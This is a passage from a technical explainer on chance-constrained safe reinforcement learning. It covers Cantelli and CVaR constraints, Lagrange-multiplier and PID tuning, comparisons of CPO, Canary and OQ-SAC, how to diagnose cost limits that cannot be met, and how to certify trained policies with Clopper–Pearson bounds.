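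K also grows without limit as γ approaches 1, reaching about 141,000 at γ = 0.999. The reported experiments use undiscounted costs (γ = 1), for which K is infinite, so the theorem gives no usable figure for those runs. The same argument can be adapted to undiscounted episodes of T steps by replacing K with √(2δ) · T², which is 3.5 for the five-tile lake and about 141,000 for an episode of 1,000 steps.

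The theorem would have two gaps even if K were small. First, it requires bounded costs and assumes that the advantages and current moments are known, so it ignores the estimation error from a small batch, as does CPO's analysis. Second, the bound on B applies only to normal updates. In EcoAnt and PointGoal, Canary's final policies were closer to the limit than the 7 standard deviations required by ε = 0.02, so B was still positive and recovery updates remained likely.

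None of the three kinds of update guarantees the chance constraint. For the two that keep the predicted mean at or below ℓ, Tangri and Calliess prove only that the new policy's actual mean is at most σ/k above ℓ, provided σ is at least kKΔ₁. A policy with a higher mean would break the chance constraint, by the inequality for unusually low costs, but a policy within this limit may break it too. The update from 50% to 43% ice would need a σ of at least 216, and even the all-ice route has a σ of only 6.7.

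In practice CPO does much better than its worst case. Achiam and colleagues found that it came close to satisfying its constraint in simulated robot tasks. They also added a safety margin by adding to each step's cost the predicted probability that the agent would soon enter an unsafe state, which almost made up for the remaining approximation errors. The evidence for Canary also comes mainly from its tests, where the average violation rate was 0.2% in EcoAnt and 1.1% in PointGoal, against a threshold of 2%. The theorem adds little to that evidence.

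### Using a Lagrange multiplier

A designer can also enforce the Cantelli constraint without a trust region solver, by adding a penalty with an adjustable weight w, as Chow and colleagues do for the chance and CVaR constraints. The algorithm then maximises

expected reward − w(μ + kσ − ℓ),

and raises w while μ + kσ is above ℓ. Using the unsquared form avoids the trap in B, because adding the same amount to every episode's cost always raises μ + kσ by that amount. Any policy that meets the constraint also has μ ≤ ℓ, so the mean doesn't need a second constraint.

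The gradient of σ follows from the gradient of the variance, since ∇σ = ∇σ²/(2σ). This gives

∇(μ + kσ) = (1 − kμ/σ)∇μ + (k/2σ)∇E[C²].

In terms of whole episodes, with Z again the sum of ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) over the steps, this equals

E[ (C + k(C − μ)²/(2σ)) · Z ].

The expression in the inner brackets is a penalty for each episode, which w then multiplies. On the all-ice route at ε = 0.05, it increases slowly at first and then steeply:

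| Slips | Episode cost | Penalty per unit of w |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 10.6 |
| 1 | 12.5 | 20.6 |
| 2 | 22.5 | 95.6 |
| 3 | 32.5 | 235.6 |

The first version of the formula is more convenient when the algorithm uses critics. The algorithm multiplies the cost advantage by 1 − kμ/σ and the squared-cost advantage by k/(2σ), adds the two products, and subtracts w times their sum from the reward advantage. Any policy-gradient method, such as PPO, can then use the result.

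The formula for ∇σ divides by σ, so it becomes zero divided by zero when every episode in a batch has the same cost. When σ is small but not zero, the factor k/(2σ) is large, but the squared deviations it multiplies shrink faster than σ. The gradient of σ therefore shrinks to zero along with σ, as long as σ and the deviations come from the same batch and Z is bounded.

The penalty can become very large when the algorithm combines a new episode's cost with a running estimate of σ. Suppose an agent has settled on the snow route, with a mean cost of 10, and the running estimate has fallen to 0.1. The agent then tries one ice tile and slips, which brings the episode's total cost to 18.5. At ε = 0.05, that episode gets a penalty of about 1,600 per unit of w. The small estimate magnifies errors in the critics in the same way.

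A simple remedy is to replace σ with √(σ² + c₀²), where c₀ is a small constant. The replacement is never less than σ, so a policy that meets the modified constraint also meets the original one. With c₀ = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, the change lowers the effective limit by at most 0.44. Canary avoids the problem because B contains σ² and no division by σ.

### Keeping the multiplier from oscillating

After each policy update, the usual rule adds a multiple of the current violation to w and keeps w from falling below zero. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, point out that control engineers call this integral control, since w is a running total of past violations. While the constraint is violated, w keeps growing, so it is highest when the policy first meets the limit. The penalty then pushes costs further down than necessary and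 lowers reward. w falls far enough for costs to rise again only after they have been below the limit for a while, and they may then overshoot it.

Their remedy is PID control, which adds two terms. Write v for the current violation, here μ + kσ − ℓ, and I for the running total of v, which cannot fall below zero. The new weight is

w = K_P · v + K_I · I + K_D · (increase in v since the last update),

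or zero if this is negative. The last term counts only increases, so it resists rising costs without slowing a fall. Setting K_P and K_D to zero gives back the usual rule. In the following example, K_I = 0.1, K_D = 0, and the violation falls from 10 to −5 over five updates:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violation v | 10 | 10 | 5 | 0 | −5 |
| w, integral only | 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2 |
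| w, with K_P = 0.2 | 3 | 4 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1 |

The proportional term makes w react sooner and then ease off before the policy reaches the limit.

Stooke and colleagues tested this with PPO on Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks. With the usual rule, costs oscillated or overshot in most environments. The proportional term removed most of the oscillation and kept rewards high over a wide range of K_I. Raising K_I alone also stopped the oscillation, but when K_I was high, w swung between extremes and the agent earned less reward. The derivative term prevented overshoot. They also divided the combined gradient by 1 + w to keep a large w from producing a huge update.

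The quantity μ + kσ is harder to control than mean cost because its estimate is noisier. On the all-ice route at ε = 0.05, the standard error of kσ is nearly four times that of the mean. The proportional term passes this noise directly into w, and the derivative term responds to the noise in the differences between batches. Stooke and colleagues smoothed both terms even though they limited only mean cost, and a Cantelli version would probably need more smoothing or larger batches.

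### Choosing between a trust region and a multiplier

The trust region is easiest to justify when violations during training do real damage. CPO and Canary recompute their constraint weights at each update, so they don't rely on a multiplier that can lag behind the policy. Achiam and colleagues compared CPO with a multiplier method that used the same trust region. In one task, a four-legged robot earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower safe area. The multiplier method roughly met the limit until the robot learned to run, at about the 350th iteration, when costs began to rise faster than the multiplier could adjust. In simpler tasks, starting the multiplier at 1,000 prevented violations but could substantially reduce reward.

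Later comparisons favour CPO less. Stooke and colleagues cite a 2019 study on Safety Gym, with Achiam among its authors, in which simple multiplier methods did as well as CPO or better. Results in *Saute RL* (2022) suggest that the choice of constraint can matter more than the way of enforcing it. These are episode costs during training on a task with a simulated car:

| Method | Mean cost | 90% quantile | 99% quantile |
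|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 19.9 | 52 | 68 |
| CPO | 16.8 | 53 | 73 |
| Multiplier on mean cost | 16.7 | 51 | 64 |
| PID multiplier on mean cost | 13.7 | 48 | 83 |
| Multiplier on CVaR | 1.0 | 0 | 39 |

CPO and the ordinary multiplier produce almost the same costs, while the multiplier on CVaR produces far lower costs in the tail. PID control made no significant difference here even after much tuning, so its advantage in the tests by Stooke and colleagues may not carry over to other implementations.

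The main practical drawback of a multiplier is that it needs tuning. Tangri and Calliess tried many settings for CPPO, the PPO method with a multiplier on CVaR. In EcoAnt, raising the proportional gain to 600 reduced violations, but only to about twice the 2% threshold. From 1,200 upwards, training became unstable and the agent lost its reward. In IcyLake, all 12 settings ended with 32% to 37% of episodes over the limit. The trust region methods used CPO's default radius without tuning it.

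This comparison can't show whether the multiplier or the CVaR constraint was at fault, because none of the baselines uses a multiplier with the Cantelli constraint. Testing that combination against Canary would show which was at fault. Until someone runs that test, a designer who trains in a simulator and already has a working PPO program has good reason to try the multiplier first, since it needs no second-order solver, line search or recovery rule.

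Stooke and colleagues published their code in rlpyt, a reinforcement learning library. The code limits mean cost, so a designer must add the cost so far to the state, add a critic for squared cost, and pass μ + kσ − ℓ to the controller. Tangri and Calliess give pseudocode for Canary, the formulas for the solver and the settings they used. To turn a working CPO program into Canary, a designer would have to add the same state variable and critic, the second constraint and the recovery rule.

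## Setting the limits and recognising one that cannot be met

A designer has to choose a cost limit ℓ and a violation threshold ε before training starts, and some pairs are impossible for any policy to meet. Given such a pair, an algorithm keeps giving up reward to lower cost but never reaches the limit. The designer can find many of these pairs before the main run by training a policy only for low cost.

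### Choosing ℓ and ε

1. Set ℓ at the cost where the harm occurs. In EcoAnt this is the energy in the battery, which is 150 units in the later tests by Tangri and Calliess.
2. Set ε from the number of episodes the agent will run and the number of violations that would be acceptable. An agent that runs 200 episodes a month and may have four violations on average needs ε = 0.02.
3. Train a policy for low cost alone, ignoring reward.
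4. Run the finished policy for a fresh batch of episodes, say 1,000, and estimate μ and σ.
5. If μ is below ℓ, compute the smallest ε that Cantelli's inequality can guarantee for this policy, σ²/(σ² + (ℓ − μ)²).

Suppose the low-cost policy has μ = 20 and σ = 10. The guarantee then depends on ℓ as follows:

| Cost limit ℓ | Smallest ε |
|---|---|
| 40 | 20% |
| 60 | 5.9% |
| 80 | 2.7% |
| 90 | 2.0% |
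| 120 | 1.0% |

With ℓ = 60, the designer can set a 6% threshold but not a 2% one. A 2% threshold needs a limit of at least 20 + 7 × 10 = 90, or a policy with the same mean and a standard deviation of at most 5.7. Leaving some margin is wise because the guarantee at ℓ = 60 weakens from 5.9% to 8.3% if the true σ is 12 instead of 10.

To find the "low cost" policy in step 3, training should minimise μ + kσ, with k set by the desired ε, rather than the mean alone. On the frozen lake, the all-ice route has the lowest mean cost but guarantees only 44.4% at ℓ = 15, while the snow route guarantees any ε. Minimising the mean is still a reasonable first try. If the resulting policy passes, the limit can be met, but if it fails, another policy might still meet it.

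A policy that passes may also be useless. A robot trained to run can stand still and never break its speed limit, so it has zero cost and meets every threshold. The designer should repeat steps 3 to 5, giving reward more weight each time, until the policy does the job well enough. If that policy has μ = 35 and σ = 15, the smallest ε it can meet at ℓ = 60 is about 26%, and a 2% threshold would require raising the limit to 140.

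### Three reasons a run misses its limit

*The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) traces infeasibility to two causes, an imperfect policy and a badly designed constraint. A Cantelli constraint is stricter than the chance constraint it replaces, so it can be badly designed in two ways. Either no policy can meet the chance constraint, or some policies can but none of them meets the Cantelli constraint.

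A lake with nothing but ice illustrates both. The agent has only one route, which exceeds a limit of 15 in 8.1% of episodes. At ε = 0.05, no policy meets the chance constraint. At ε = 0.10, the route meets the chance constraint but not the Cantelli constraint, because μ + kσ = 7.5 + 3 × 6.71 = 27.6, which is above 15.

In the remaining case, a suitable policy exists but training doesn't find it. CPPO, for example, failed on IcyLake even with the multiplier at its maximum, although other methods met the 2% threshold there.

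The designer can usually tell these cases apart by plotting the violation rate and μ + kσ during training, and comparing them with a run that ignores reward:

| Case | Violation rate | μ + kσ | Run that ignores reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No policy meets the chance constraint | Levels off above ε | Levels off above ℓ | Violation rate still above ε |
| Some policy meets the chance constraint, but none meets the Cantelli constraint | Can fall below ε | Levels off above ℓ | μ + kσ still above ℓ |
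| Training misses a suitable policy | Often above ε, and varies between seeds or methods | Often above ℓ, and varies in the same way | May meet both |

The multiplier can rise steadily in all three cases, because the usual method, as *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) describes it, keeps raising it until the policy satisfies the constraint. In Canary, the corresponding sign is a long run of recovery updates.

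Failed runs cannot prove that a limit is impossible to meet, however many there are, because they might all have missed a policy that meets it. In a small problem with known transition probabilities, the lowest achievable violation probability can be calculated directly, using the recursion over the remaining budget and taking the minimum over actions at every step. If the result is above the allowed probability, no policy can meet the limit. This calculation is much easier than finding the most rewarding policy within the limit, because it ignores reward.

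Canary's runs on EcoAnt and PointGoal look like the second case. Tangri and Calliess report that no seed met the Cantelli constraint by the end of its run, although most violation rates were below the 2% threshold. But an ant that applied no torque would use little or no energy, so it should meet the constraint easily. The limit is probably too strict for an ant that also has to run. A designer who sees these curves should ask how much reward is possible within the constraint.

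### Why an unsafe start makes training harder

An untrained policy may exceed ℓ in nearly every episode. If all 50 episodes in a batch exceed it, the indicator is always 1, so the batch contains no information about which actions would reduce violations. The Cantelli constraint still distinguishes an episode that costs 70 from one that costs 200. However, Canary's recovery updates ignore reward, so the policy may learn to do very little before it learns anything useful, and then collect few episodes that show how to earn reward at low cost.

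In the first version of their paper, Tangri and Calliess tested agents in EcoAnt with batteries of 500 and 50 units, allowing the battery to run out in at most 10% of episodes. With the 500-unit battery, agents started within the limit, and Canary never exceeded it during training. With the 50-unit battery, agents started over the limit, and Canary was the only constrained method that limited battery use while earning competitive reward. CPO and CPPO struggled to earn reward within the limit. The smaller battery also made the task harder, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of starting over the limit.

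A designer who has followed the procedure already has a low-cost policy and can start the main run from it. If that policy has stopped exploring, the designer can instead begin with a higher ℓ and lower it in stages.

### Where training controlled the tail and where it did not

Tetteh and Fleming studied when training can bring a policy's worst episodes within the cost limit without losing its reward. They measured CVaR at ε = 0.1 by averaging the ten highest-cost episodes out of 100 test episodes, and compared it with Safety-Gymnasium's limit of 25. Because the Cantelli constraint implies the CVaR constraint, a policy whose CVaR exceeds the limit also violates the Cantelli constraint at the same ε and ℓ, though it may still meet the chance constraint.

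They began with five standard algorithms that limit mean cost: CPO, the related method FOCOPS, and versions of PPO, TRPO and SAC with a Lagrange multiplier. On three navigation tasks, where a robot must avoid hazards, CVaR was 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget. On PointGoal1, three of the algorithms earned a reward of about 25, with mean costs of 47 to 52 and CVaRs of 110 to 134. CPO reduced the mean cost to 19, but its reward was only 2.9 and its CVaR was 139.

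That CPO result was the only one of the nine combinations of algorithm and task with a mean cost within budget. The other eight exceeded the budget, so their high tail costs aren't evidence that meeting a mean constraint leaves the tail uncontrolled. A later test on PointPush1 is a better example, because a multiplier on mean cost gave a mean of 8 and a CVaR of 76.

Next, they tried four families of stricter constraints, in 38 runs on PointGoal1 and PointButton1:

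| Family | Runs | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility gating | 13 | Predict whether the agent can stay safe, and give priority to safety where it can't |
| Budget as state | 4 | Show the agent its remaining budget, and replace reward with a penalty once it runs out |
| Tail-driven multiplier | 12 | Adjust the multiplier using the CVaR, or the mean plus k standard deviations, of the last ten episodes |
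| Quantile critic | 9 | Estimate quantiles of future cost for each state and action, and penalise the highest |

As the constraints became stronger, reward fell towards zero but the cost tail never came within budget. CVaR stayed above about 130 on PointGoal1 and between 200 and 420 on PointButton1. Each configuration had only one seed. Only 17 of the PointGoal1 policies, including an unconstrained one, had the standard test measurements.

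With the tail-driven multiplier, the spread of costs affected only the size of the multiplier, which multiplied a prediction of mean cost. A policy could therefore lower its penalty only by lowering its mean cost, even when the spread of its costs was the problem. For this reason, the method doesn't test a Cantelli constraint with a Lagrange multiplier, although it resembles one.

These failures don't prove that a budget of 25 is impossible. If the robot starts clear of fixed hazards, it incurs no cost by standing still. So when training produces a policy with almost no reward and a CVaR above 130, a much safer policy with about the same reward exists. It is still unknown whether a safe policy with high reward exists. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that hazards may lie in places the robot needs to cross, which would make it hard to penalise cost without also penalising progress.

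(Canary's low violation rate on PointGoal doesn't contradict these results, because its limit there was 100, four times as high.)

Results were much better in locomotion, where simulated robots had to move without exceeding a speed threshold. Tetteh and Fleming tested OQ-SAC, a controller that penalises the upper quantiles of predicted cost and shifts its exploration towards actions that look promising under optimistic estimates. The table gives mean reward, then CVaR:

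| Task | OQ-SAC | SAC with multiplier | PPO with multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,868 / 0 | 3,255 / 597 | 3,146 / 581 |
| Hopper | 877 / 1.0 | 1,164 / 97 | 517 / 18 |
| Ant | 2,656 / 0.9 | 2,909 / 6.1 | 171 / 15 |
| Walker2d | 1,617 / 10.7 | 1,273 / 6.8 | 551 / 54 |

OQ-SAC met the budget on every seed except one of the five on Walker2d, where CVaR was 28.3. SAC with a multiplier met it on every seed on Ant and Walker2d. PPO with a multiplier exceeded it on at least one seed in every task, even where its average CVaR was below 25. No method met the budget on the four navigation tasks in the same comparison, where CVaR ranged from 76 to 475.

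OQ-SAC did not need its quantile penalty to stay within budget on HalfCheetah and Hopper, the two tasks where the penalty was removed. With a penalty on mean cost instead, its CVaR was 0 on HalfCheetah and 0.5 on Hopper. Its reward on Hopper was also higher than with the quantile penalty, at 1,246 compared with 877, though results varied widely between seeds. Removing the exploration shift but keeping the quantile penalty also kept costs within budget on both tasks. All versions used a fixed multiplier chosen for each task, so their success may depend on that choice.

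Plain multiplier methods could also produce a safe tail when trained with a budget below 25. On HalfCheetah, SAC with a mean budget of 10 had a safe tail and a reward of 1,693, well below OQ-SAC's. On Hopper, a budget of 5 gave safe tails with rewards of 1,000 for SAC and 1,319 for PPO. PPO had no safe tail on HalfCheetah at any budget tested. These were single-seed runs, so they show that such policies exist but not how reliably training finds them.

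A low CVaR isn't enough to call a method successful. WCSAC's safe policies on Ant, for example, had an average reward of −683.

### How often episodes are both safe and rewarding

Tetteh and Fleming propose judging whether training can control the tail by how often a policy produces episodes that are both within budget and high in reward. OQ-SAC stayed within budget in all 200 test episodes on HalfCheetah and 99.5% of those on Walker2d, and the median reward of these safe episodes was over 2,900 in both environments. On PointGoal2, safe episodes earned almost nothing. On PointButton1, some safe episodes earned high reward, but only 7% of episodes were safe.

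The indicator is partly circular when the policy already has a safe tail, since nearly all its episodes must then be within budget. It would be more useful if it could predict whether further training will help an unsafe policy. There is a hint of this on HalfCheetah, where 85 of 200 episodes cost more than 250 under the ordinary multiplier method, but others formed a separate low-cost group. Other methods then found policies that were always safe. On PointButton1, costs were spread out, with no separate low-cost group.

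They also varied the number of hazards on PointGoal1, keeping OQ-SAC's settings fixed and using one seed:

| Hazards | Mean reward | Episodes within budget | Mean reward when within budget | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.9 | 90% | 28.0 | 40.9 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 94% | −0.4 | 116.2 |
| 4 | 27.3 | 62% | 27.4 | 82.3 |
| 8 | 26.8 | 34% | 27.7 | 176.9 |
| 16 | 6.8 | 63% | 4.9 | 397.2 |

None of these policies passes the CVaR test for a safe tail. But the policy with one hazard exceeded the budget in exactly 10% of test episodes, so on this sample it meets a 10% chance constraint without losing reward. It succeeds for a designer who cares only how often the cost exceeds ℓ, although 100 episodes are too few to be confident of the rate.

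The evidence for the indicator is an association across eight tasks. The tail was controlled in all the locomotion tasks and none of the navigation tasks, so some other difference between the two kinds of task could explain the association. Most results come from three seeds, and each CVaR comes from ten episodes. A designer can use the indicator to decide what to try next, but a low value doesn't prove that a limit is impossible to meet.

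### Loosening a constraint that is too strict

If no policy meets the chance constraint, the designer has to change ℓ, ε or the task. If only the Cantelli constraint cannot be met, a less strict condition may be enough. Suppose again that μ = 20, σ = 10 and ℓ = 60, and that the designer wants ε = 0.02.

One option is to train with a larger ε than the designer wants and count violations on fresh episodes. When Tangri and Calliess varied the threshold, Canary's violation rates settled at between a quarter and half of ε, so doubling ε is a reasonable first try. Raising it from 0.02 to 0.04 lowers k from 7 to 4.9. That is still too high for the policy in the example, which needs k to be 4 or less and therefore an ε of at least about 0.059.

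Hou and Roald (2020), in *Chance Constraint Tuning for Optimal Power Flow*, search for k systematically when scheduling power generation under uncertain supply and demand. The search starts with a range from 0 to the Cantelli multiplier:

1. Solve the problem with k at the midpoint of the range.
2. Count violations in a set of samples.
3. If there are too few, lower the top of the range to the midpoint. If there are too many, raise the bottom to the midpoint.
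4. Repeat until the violation rate is close to ε.

Tuning used 10,000 samples, and evaluation used 100,000 separate ones. The search relies on violations falling as k rises. In reinforcement learning, each step needs a new training run, and differences between seeds can hide the effect of a small change in k. Seven steps narrow the range of k from 7 to about 0.05, but running several seeds at each step would make the search much more reliable.

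After this recalibration, the guarantee no longer holds for every cost distribution with the same mean and variance. *Safe Real-Time Optimization using Multi-Fidelity Gaussian Processes* (2021), which uses the same multiplier, warns that tuning it voids any guarantee. A designer who estimates μ and σ from episodes never had the full guarantee, so loses less in practice. Fresh episodes can still support a statistical claim about the final policy in the environment that produced them. The recalibration also weakens the limit on large overshoots. A policy that meets the Cantelli constraint costs 2ℓ or more in at most 0.5% of episodes at k = 7, and at most 1.5% at k = 4.

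A justified assumption about the shape of the distribution still gives a guarantee, but only for distributions with that shape. Assuming a single peak lowers the multiplier at ε = 0.02 to 4.61, but that isn't enough here because the limit would still have to be 66.1. Assuming a Gaussian distribution lowers the required limit to 40.5, but rare accidents make that assumption hard to justify.

Constraining CVaR instead still guarantees the chance constraint, and it requires no assumption about the shape of the cost distribution. If the costs in the example were roughly Gaussian, CVaR would be about 44, well within the limit. However, the CVaR estimate is often noisier at small ε, and the constraint limits large overshoots less tightly.

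A tighter mean budget is the easiest change for a designer who already has a working method for expected cost. Markov's inequality guarantees the chance constraint only if the budget is at most εℓ. In the example εℓ is 1.2, which no policy can meet if the lowest possible mean is 20. In the study by Tetteh and Fleming it was 2.5, so the budgets of 5 and 10 that succeeded had no guarantee and had to be tested. Like recalibration, this approach needs fresh episodes to show that the policy meets ε.

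Changing the task can preserve the full Cantelli guarantee, but only for the new task. A slower robot, a larger battery or a clearer route may lower μ and σ or raise ℓ. Shortening the episodes can make the constraint easier to meet without making the agent safer. For example, if a designer splits one long job into ten independent episodes and allows each a 2% chance of violation, the job's chance of at least one violation can be as high as 18%.

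## Checking the trained policy

A policy can satisfy the Cantelli constraint in training and still have a violation probability above ε. The constraint guarantees p ≤ ε only if it holds for the true mean and variance, and training estimates both from small batches. Training also selects policies that did well on those batches, and some did well by luck. Suppose a designer saves 20 checkpoints, which are copies of the policy from different points in training, and runs each for 50 episodes. If every checkpoint has a true violation probability of 4%, there is a 94% chance that at least one shows no violations.

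The policy also keeps changing during training. Tangri and Calliess averaged violation rates over the second half of training, so their figures describe many policies rather than the final one. In PointGoal the average was 1.1%. After they subtracted counting noise, the rate within a run still had a standard deviation of about 0.6 percentage points. A checkpoint two standard deviations above the average would exceed the limit in 2.3% of episodes, over the 2% threshold.

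Guarantees that cover all of training get weaker with each update. In the analysis by Mestres and colleagues, the probability that the guarantee fails grows in proportion to the number of updates. For 95% confidence over 1,000 updates, each update can have a failure probability of only 0.00005. A test after training checks a single policy, so it can have a failure probability of 0.05 at the same confidence.

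### Counting violations in fresh episodes

1. Freeze the policy, including any running averages that it uses to rescale its inputs.
2. Choose the number of test episodes, N, before seeing any results.
3. Run N independent episodes that played no part in training the policy or choosing it.
4. Count the episodes whose cost exceeds ℓ. Call this number k.
5. Compute an upper bound on p, and accept the policy if the bound is at most ε.

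The Clopper–Pearson bound suits step 5 because it is exact for any number of episodes. For 95% confidence, it is the probability p̄ at which k or fewer violations would occur in 5% of tests:

Σⱼ₌₀ᵏ (N choose j) p̄ʲ (1 − p̄)ᴺ⁻ʲ = 0.05.

If the true p is higher than p̄, the chance of a count of k or lower is less than 5%. The bound therefore falls below the true p in at most 5% of tests, whatever the distribution of costs.

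With no violations, the formula reduces to (1 − p̄)ᴺ = 0.05, which gives these sample sizes:

| Violation threshold ε | Episodes needed with no violations |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 59 |
| 0.02 | 149 |
| 0.01 | 299 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 |

Showing with 95% confidence that a policy's failure probability is below ε takes roughly 3/ε episodes with no failures. *ProbTest* (2025), a unit-testing method for programs that use randomness, ran trained agents 299 and 2,995 times to check thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001. When an agent's failure probability, estimated from 100,000 runs, was above the threshold, the method detected the violation at least 99% of the time. On a physical robot with ten-second episodes, the 149 episodes needed for a threshold of 0.02 take about 25 minutes, not counting resets, and 2,995 take more than eight hours.

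A test that allows no violations often rejects good policies. A larger test can allow a few and still give 95% confidence that p is at most 2%:

| Episodes | Most violations allowed | Chance of passing if p = 1% | Chance of passing if p = 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 149 | 0 | 22% | 74% |
| 236 | 1 | 32% | 92% |
| 313 | 2 | 39% | 97% |
| 456 | 4 | 52% | over 99% |
| 1,000 | 12 | 79% | over 99% |

For example, four violations in 500 episodes give an upper bound of 1.8%, so the policy passes. With five violations, the bound is 2.1% and the policy fails, even though the observed rate is only 1%. A designer who expects p to be close to ε needs a large test.

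Tetteh and Fleming ran each policy for 200 episodes. OQ-SAC had no violations on HalfCheetah, which gives an upper bound of 1.5% on the violation probability. It had one on Walker2d, which was enough to raise the bound to 2.35%, above a 2% threshold.

*How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (2024) calls the Clopper–Pearson bound loose and proposes alternatives that may need fewer episodes. But *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (2023) notes that no method can improve on the one-sided bound without adding randomness. A randomized method can give two people different bounds for the same violation count.

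### Testing several checkpoints

If a designer tests ten checkpoints separately, each with p just above 2%, there is about a 40% chance that at least one completes 149 episodes without a violation. The simplest correction divides the 5% error probability among the ten checkpoints, so each gets 0.5% and needs 263 violation-free episodes instead of 149. The designer can then deploy any checkpoint that passes, including the one with the highest reward.

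*Minimum Sufficient Communication for Independent Behaviour Tree Robot Teams* (2026) uses this correction to choose how much robots should communicate. It tests the candidate policies on fresh scenarios, computes Clopper–Pearson bounds that hold simultaneously for all candidates, and, from those that pass, picks the policy with the least communication.

Choosing one checkpoint from a separate batch and then testing only that one usually takes fewer episodes. In either case, the episodes from a failed test can't be reused for another test, because retraining the policy until it passes on the same 149 episodes turns them into training data. Running a new batch after each failure avoids this but still gives the policy another chance to pass by luck, so the 5% has to cover the planned retries too.

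### Comparing the count with a Cantelli bound

In EcoAnt, Cantelli's bound on the probability of violating the limit was typically 2.6%, and no amount of testing can bring it below 2%. If the finished policy violates the limit in 0.2% of episodes, the average rate during training, then counting violations in 236 episodes has a 92% chance of certifying that the policy meets the 2% threshold.

Counting is also better when the mean and variance are uncertain, because it needs no upper limit on costs. A Cantelli bound is more useful when a designer can calculate the mean and variance from a known model but can't run about 3/ε episodes.

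The cost of each episode is still worth recording. With a limit of 60, two policies with no violations in 149 episodes get the same upper bound on p, even if one policy's highest cost is 25 and the other's is 59. With 95% confidence, the highest cost in 149 episodes is at least the VaR at ε = 0.02, so the first policy would also have passed with a limit of 25.

### Separating seeds from episodes

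Running the same training algorithm with different random seeds produces different policies. The share of seeds that pass measures how reliably the method produces an acceptable policy, while the violation rate p measures how often a single policy violates the limit across episodes. A method can pass on only half its seeds and still produce a policy with p = 0.1%.

In Tangri and Calliess's tests, Canary's average violation rate in late training was within 2% on all 30 seeds in EcoAnt and on 26 of 30 in both PointGoal and IcyLake. By the Wilson interval, a standard confidence interval for a proportion, 26 out of 30 is compatible with a true pass rate from 70% to 95%. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) calculates the same interval for robot training runs, where ten successes out of ten give 72% to 100%. Safe reinforcement learning studies commonly use three seeds, and three successes out of three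 give 44% to 100%.

Pooling episodes from all the seeds can hide a dangerous policy. Suppose 30 policies, one per seed, each run for 100 episodes, and 30 of the 3,000 episodes exceed the limit. The pooled rate is 1%, but one policy might account for all 30 violations, giving it a rate of 30%. The designer should test the policy that will be deployed using only episodes from that policy.

### Reporting the result

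A report on a trained policy should include:

| Quantity | What to give with it |
|---|---|
| Mean cost | The cost limit and the number of test episodes |
| Violation probability | The count k out of N and the 95% upper bound |
| CVaR | The tail fraction and the number of episodes in the tail |
| Reward | The mean, and the mean over episodes that stayed within the limit |
| Share of training runs that pass | The number of seeds and the pass criterion |

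CVaR measures how severe the worst episodes are, which a count of violations does not, but the estimate uses few episodes. At ε = 0.02, only about three of 149 test episodes fall in the tail. The report should also include reward, because a policy that does nothing can pass every cost test.

Tetteh and Fleming call a method safe only if every seed passes. Their 100 test episodes per policy are enough to certify a 10% threshold if at most four episodes exceed the budget. They are too few to certify a 2% threshold, because even with no violations the upper bound on the probability of exceeding the budget is 3%. On the PointGoal1 task with one hazard, where 10 of 100 episodes exceeded the budget, the upper bound is about 16%.

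### Running the policy as it will be deployed

Many training algorithms learn a policy that samples its actions, but researchers often test it by taking its mean or most probable action instead, as Tetteh and Fleming did. Suppose a policy on the frozen lake chooses ice with probability 40% at every tile. Its most probable action is always snow, so testing it with that action gives a cost of 10 and no violations of the limit of 15. If the deployed agent samples its actions, it exceeds the limit in 15.9% of episodes.

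If the limit applies to the undiscounted total cost, the test must also use that total. Suppose a robot incurs a cost of 1 on each of the last 100 steps of a 1,000-step episode. The total is 100, but with a discount factor of 0.99 the discounted cost is about 0.007. Tetteh and Fleming trained their critics on discounted costs but tested the policies on undiscounted totals, which is the right test for their limit.

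The episodes have to be independent too. If 149 episodes share 15 hazard layouts, they provide much less evidence about new layouts than if each episode had its own. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) resets the simulator to a new random state and draws fresh noise before each episode so that the Clopper–Pearson bound applies.

### Testing under changed conditions

A certificate covers only the distribution of episodes in the test. One way to extend it to deployment is to bound the total variation distance between the test and deployment distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. If this distance is at most 0.01, a policy certified at 2% in the test is certified at 3% in deployment. However, small differences accumulate over an episode. If the distribution of the next state differs by 0.001 at every step, the distributions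 of 1,000-step episodes can differ by as much as 0.63, which makes the bound useless.

A safety threshold calibrated under one policy isn't directly valid for the next. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) therefore adds a margin based on how much the update could worsen the result from the same starting state. For episode cost, if an update can add at most 5 to any episode, a policy certified for a limit of 55 still meets a limit of 60 after the update. The difficulty is proving that the cost can't rise by more than 5.

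GS and colleagues instead test the policy directly, adding noise to its observations and actions and changing the environment's dynamics. Their method is for a buyer who can send observations to a policy and receive actions but can't inspect its internals. An episode counts as a failure if the agent exceeds its cost budget or doesn't complete the task, so a policy can't pass by ending its episodes early. The method computes a Clopper–Pearson bound on the failure probability for each setting of the noise and dynamics. The settings where the bound is low enough form the policy's operational design domain, the range of conditions in which it may be used.

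To have 95% confidence in every setting at once, the designer needs the same correction as for several checkpoints. With 25 settings and ε = 0.02, each setting needs 308 episodes without a violation, or 7,700 in total. The result applies only to the settings tested, so a policy that works with noisy sensors may still fail on a slippery floor.

### Risk over many episodes

A small violation probability per episode accumulates. At 2% per episode, the chance of at least one violation in 100 independent episodes is

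1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%.

Even if the chance of a violation is only 0.2% per episode, the chance of at least one in 100 independent episodes is 18%. If the designer wants that chance to be at most 5%, the per-episode limit ε has to be about 0.0005, and certifying that with 95% confidence takes 5,841 episodes without a violation.

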